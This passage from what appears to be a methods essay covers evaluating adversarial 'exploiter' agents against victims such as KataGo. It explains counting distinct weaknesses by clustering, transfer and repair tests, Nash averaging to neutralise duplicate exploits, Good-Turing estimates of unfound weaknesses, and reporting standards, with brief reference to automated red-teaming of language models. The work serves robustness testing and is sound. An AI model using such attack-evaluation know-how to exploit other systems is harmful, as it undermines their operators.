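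Counting exploits by preset category, such as AED's three types of accident, measures how much of a list the exploiters have covered. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) scores attacks partly by how many of six threat categories they reach. That count can't rise above six, however many separate flaws each category contains.

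Even a much finer list can hide large differences. In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) had coding agents search old versions of 20 software projects for bugs, then compared the findings with the bugs the projects' maintainers later fixed. They sorted all the bugs into 33 types. Within a type, runs of the same agent typically overlapped about six times as much with each other as with the maintainers' fixes. The agents and the maintainers mostly found different bugs of the same type.

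Clustering groups exploits by the similarity of their behaviour or text. Kwon and colleagues used it to sort attacks on a language model into 134 groups. The number of groups depends on which features the tester records and how similar two exploits must be to share a group. Clustering can also split one weakness and merge two others at the same time. Fuzz testers often group crashes by the last few functions the program was running. For cxxfilt, this method produced 595 groups for the nine bugs, yet about 16% of the groups mixed crashes with different causes. One bug appeared only in groups with other bugs, so a tester who kept a single crash from each group might have missed it.

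A transfer test plays each exploiter against several victims, as in the Go experiments with cyclic variants. If one victim resists exploit A but loses to exploit B, the exploits probably rely on different weaknesses. But an exploiter can also fail because it can't steer a new victim into the right position, as probably happened when the gift exploiter played the 2022 KataGo network. Two exploits with similar results may still rely on different weaknesses, because victims trained in the same way may share several. The most informative victims would be identical except that one lacked a single weakness. A tester can try to make such a pair by repairing that weakness in a copy of the victim.

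### Testing by repair

In a repair test, the tester trains a copy of the victim against exploit A until A stops working, then freezes the copy and plays exploit B against it. If B still wins, this repair has not removed the weakness B uses. For example, the runner that learned to resist the confusing blocker still lost to a blocker that tripped it.

The tester should also repair a copy against B and try A. If each repair stops both exploits, it makes sense to count one weakness. If neither repair affects the other exploit, there are two. A mixed result is harder to count. If the repair against A also stops B, but the repair against B leaves A working, B may depend on only part of the weakness that A uses.

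Software testers use much the same rule. *FuzzerAid* (2022) assigns two crashing inputs to the same bug if one minimal patch stops both crashes. The count of nine bugs in cxxfilt came from running every crashing input on 812 successive versions of the program to find which changes stopped the crashes. One change combined several repairs, so the researchers had to split it into five.

The best argument for the repair test is that it counts the separate fixes a developer has to make. It treats 134 groups of attacks as one weakness if one round of training stops them all, however varied they look, and treats two similar-looking exploits as two weaknesses if they need separate training. None of the other four tests measures the number of fixes directly.

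The main argument against counting exploits A and B as one weakness because training the victim against A also stops B is that training can change every weight in a network, whereas a software patch may change one line. B may stop working because the victim has become more cautious in general, or because training happened to alter the behaviour that B relied on. A tester can check for this by training another copy of the victim for just as long against ordinary opponents. If B fails against that copy too, the repair against A probably isn't the reason. The tester should also check that the repaired victim still does its ordinary task well.

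A repair can also be too narrow. The victim may learn to recognize A's usual opening moves but remain vulnerable to a variant with a different opening. The test then counts two weaknesses, even though a better repair would have stopped both exploits. Tseng and colleagues name the poor generalization of defences as one of the main gaps in making Go programs robust. The count therefore depends on the repair method as well as the victim. The higher count is arguably still correct for a developer who has only that method, because they would have to make both repairs.

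A frozen exploiter may make the repair look better than it is, because more training can make an old exploit work again, as it did with the cyclic attack on KataGo. The tester should give B some more training against the repaired victim before deciding that the repair has stopped it. But too much training could turn B into a different exploit.

This test takes less compute than the number of pairings suggests. Testing 20 exploits requires 20 repaired copies of the victim and 380 pairings, but most of the pairings only require playing games. In the nine rounds on KataGo, attack used 18 times as much compute as defence. At that ratio, 20 repairs would take little more compute than one additional exploiter. Where repairs take a lot of compute, the tester can cluster the exploits first and repair the victim against one or two from each cluster.

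Software testers sometimes predict what a repair would do instead of making it. Paina and colleagues asked a language model whether fixing the cause of one bug would also fix another. It found nearly 98% of 67 matches confirmed by experts and almost never matched two different bugs. But the model had access to the relevant code, and a trained network has no comparable description of how it makes decisions.

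Repair is probably the best of the five tests for someone who intends to fix the victim. A transfer test with a human description of each exploit is more practical for comparing victims that nobody will retrain.

### When eighteen exploiters use the same trick

Duplicate exploits can also distort comparisons between victims. If 18 of 20 exploiters have found trick A and the other two have found trick B, their mean score mainly measures how well the victim resists A. The table gives invented win rates for exploiters against three victims.

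| Victim | Trick A | Trick B | Mean, one exploiter per trick | Mean, 18 with A and 2 with B | Nash average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 80% | 50% | 26% | 44% |
| 2 | 60% | 20% | 40% | 56% | 44% |
| 3 | 60% | 80% | 70% | 62% | 68% |

With one exploiter per trick, victim 2 has the lowest mean. With 18 copies of A, victim 1 has the lowest mean by a wide margin, although the victims haven't changed.

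The last column uses Nash averaging, which Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues proposed in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) to remove the effect of duplicates. It treats the table as a game in which an attacker chooses an exploiter and a defender chooses a victim, each without knowing the other's choice. The attacker does best here by choosing A 60% of the time and B 40%. Victim 1 then loses 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 80% = 44% of games, and victim 2 loses 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 20% = 44%, so the defender can't do better by switching between them. A victim's Nash average is its loss rate against this mixture.

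If the table contains 18 copies of A, they share A's 60%, and the averages stay the same. When more than one equilibrium exists, the method uses the one that spreads its choices most evenly. Balduzzi and colleagues proved that adding exact copies never changes the result. They also applied the method to 20 agents on 54 Atari games, and human players tied with the best agents. They suggest that earlier reports of better-than-human performance reflected a set of games skewed towards games that agents play well.

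With only one victim, the attacker always chooses the strongest exploiter, so the Nash average is the highest score. Duplicates can distort that score only through luck, which fresh games remove. Nash averaging is therefore useful only for comparing victims, and even then it doesn't measure exploitability. For example, Victims 1 and 2 tie at 44%, but the highest scores against them are 80% and 60%.

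The method has other drawbacks. An exploiter that beats every victim in every game would take all the attacker's weight, and all the victims would tie at 100%. Balduzzi and colleagues also show that a small change in the results can make the equilibrium jump, and some of the averages with it.

*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) objects that if a method ignores copies, the tester cannot make important tasks count for more. With exploiters, the number of copies is useful because attackers are probably more likely to find a trick that 18 of 20 runs found. The tester can report the number of copies separately from the average.

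Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Deviation Ratings*, extended duplicate-proof rating to games with more than two players and games where one side's gain isn't the other's loss. Their method begins with a joint plan, which gives a probability σ(a) to every combination a of the players' choices. The rating of strategy x is what a player would gain on average by switching to x while the others follow the plan:

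r(x) = Σ σ(a) · [G(x, a′) − G(a)], summed over every combination a,

where G is that player's payoff and a′ stands for the other players' choices in a. The program chooses a plan that makes the largest of these gains as small as possible. It fixes the ratings that reach this limit, then repeats the process for the rest. A copy offers exactly the same gain as the original, so adding one leaves every rating unchanged. Adding a random mixture of existing strategies doesn't change the other ratings either. In two-player zero-sum games, the ratings equal Nash averages minus a constant.

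A third player could prevent an unbeatable exploiter from dominating the comparison. Marris and colleagues rated language models in a game where two players each choose a model and a third chooses one of 18 tasks. The third player earns more when the two models' scores are further apart, so it gains nothing from a task that every model fails. Four models tied for first, each strong on different tasks. If the third player instead chose exploiters and the other two chose victims, an exploiter that beat every victim equally would not affect the ratings.

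### Estimating what the exploiters have missed

The number of runs that found each weakness also gives a rough estimate of how much remains to be found. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) brought methods for this from ecology to software testing. An ecologist who catches insects in a forest sees some species many times and others only once, and uses the rare ones to estimate how much the sample has missed. With exploiters, each training run corresponds to a caught insect and each weakness to a species.

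The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next run finds a new weakness is

U = f₁/n,

where n is the number of runs and f₁ is the number of weaknesses that exactly one run found. Suppose 20 exploiters find four weaknesses, which turn up 14, 4, 1 and 1 times. Then f₁ is 2, and the estimate is 2/20, or 10%.

*Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion* (Chatterjee, Diaconis and Holmes, 2025) shows where the formula comes from. Each of the 20 runs can be treated in turn as the newest, with the other 19 already complete. In two of the 20 cases, the newest run would have found something new, because no other run found its weakness. The estimate assumes that the next run is about as likely to find something new.

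The 10% is a chance per run, not the share of weaknesses still unfound, and the two can be very different. Böhme ran AFL on a program that decodes images and counted the distinct paths that inputs took through its code. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, the chance that the next input would take a new path was about seven in a million. Yet he estimated that AFL still hadn't found 22% of the paths it could reach, because inputs took each of them so rarely.

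That second estimate comes from a formula called Chao1. If the runs have found S weaknesses, f₂ of them exactly twice, the estimated total is

S + ((n − 1)/n) · f₁²/(2f₂).

This form of the formula doesn't work for counts of 14, 4, 1 and 1, because f₂ is zero. For counts of 12, 4, 2, 1 and 1, it gives a total of 6.9. If one run had found one of the rarest weaknesses instead of the most common one, the counts would be 11, 4, 2, 2 and 1, and the total would be 5.2. A total that changes this much with one run isn't much use. It also isn't an estimate of what a few more runs would find. *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) reports that such totals were too high when used to predict the new meanings in a language model's next few answers.

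The Good–Turing estimate is more stable but still rough with 20 runs. Chatterjee and colleagues cite a proof that its mean squared error is at most 1/n, which allows a typical error of up to 22 percentage points here. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a stricter guarantee, which limits the error with 95% confidence to

1/n + 2.42 · √(ln(80)/n).

For 20 runs this exceeds 100 percentage points, which is too wide to be informative. Reducing it to 10 points would take about 2,600 runs. These are worst-case limits, and the actual error is usually smaller. If the two weaknesses found only once come from a large pool of very rare ones, the ordinary 95% confidence interval for two cases in 20 applies, which is about 1% to 32%.

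Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability*, point out that the estimate is cautious because it is too high on average. It isn't a dependable upper bound in small samples, although they call it one. In their simulation of 20 equally common bugs with 25 reports, the estimate was at least as high as the true value in only 53% of trials.

The estimate also depends on how the tester tells weaknesses apart. Suppose a strict clustering rule counts the 14 exploiters that share a trick as 14 separate weaknesses. Then 16 of the 20 runs have each found a weakness that no other run found, and the estimate rises from 10% to 80%. A tester who sees a high estimate should check whether the exploiters are finding new weaknesses or new versions of an old one.

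### Weaknesses beyond the reach of the training method

All these estimates assume that further runs come from the same training procedure and are independent of one another. Exploiters that each continue from the last, like the nine cyclic ones in Go, aren't independent. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking estimates of totals in fuzzing by dividing the same data into larger or smaller units and seeing whether the estimate changes. A large change would suggest that the estimate is unreliable.

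An estimate of 10% therefore gives no information about weaknesses that this procedure can't reach. Böhme makes the same point about fuzzers, whose estimates cover only the inputs they can generate. In *PROBE*, the best coding agent found only 20.8% of the bugs that maintainers later fixed, although most of its other findings were probably real bugs too. The agents tended to find the same kinds of bug, so estimates based on their runs would largely miss the bugs that maintainers find.

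An easy exploit can hide a harder one in the same way. If all 20 runs against KataGo had found the passing exploit, f₁ would have been zero, and so would the estimated chance of finding anything new, even though KataGo also had the cyclic weakness. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas discuss software bugs that nobody can reach until developers fix another bug, and they limit each estimate to the program's current state. A tester should likewise start a new count after every repair.

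A low estimate is a good reason to change the testing procedure rather than stop testing. The next exploiter is more likely to find something new if it has a different starting point or objective, or if it trains against a repaired victim.

### What a report should contain

A report on a population of exploiters should give readers enough detail to judge both the lower bound and the count of weaknesses.

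- **The best retested score.** This is the highest score on fresh games, with its margin of error. The candidates should include ordinary opponents.
- **The full spread.** The report should give every exploiter's score, including those of failed runs, and how many exploiters used each trick.
- **The transfer matrix.** As in the Go experiments, each exploiter should play every available victim, including earlier versions and repaired copies.
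- **The repair results.** For each repair, the report should say which exploits stopped working, whether they recovered with further training, and how well the victim still performs its ordinary task. If the researchers tested for distinct weaknesses in some other way, they should describe the rule they used, because any estimate of unfound weaknesses depends on it.
- **The budget per exploiter.** This means the game steps and computation for each run, plus any training inherited from earlier exploiters and the cost of abandoned attempts. Without these figures, a reader can't tell whether a victim survived because it was robust or because each exploiter stopped training too soon.
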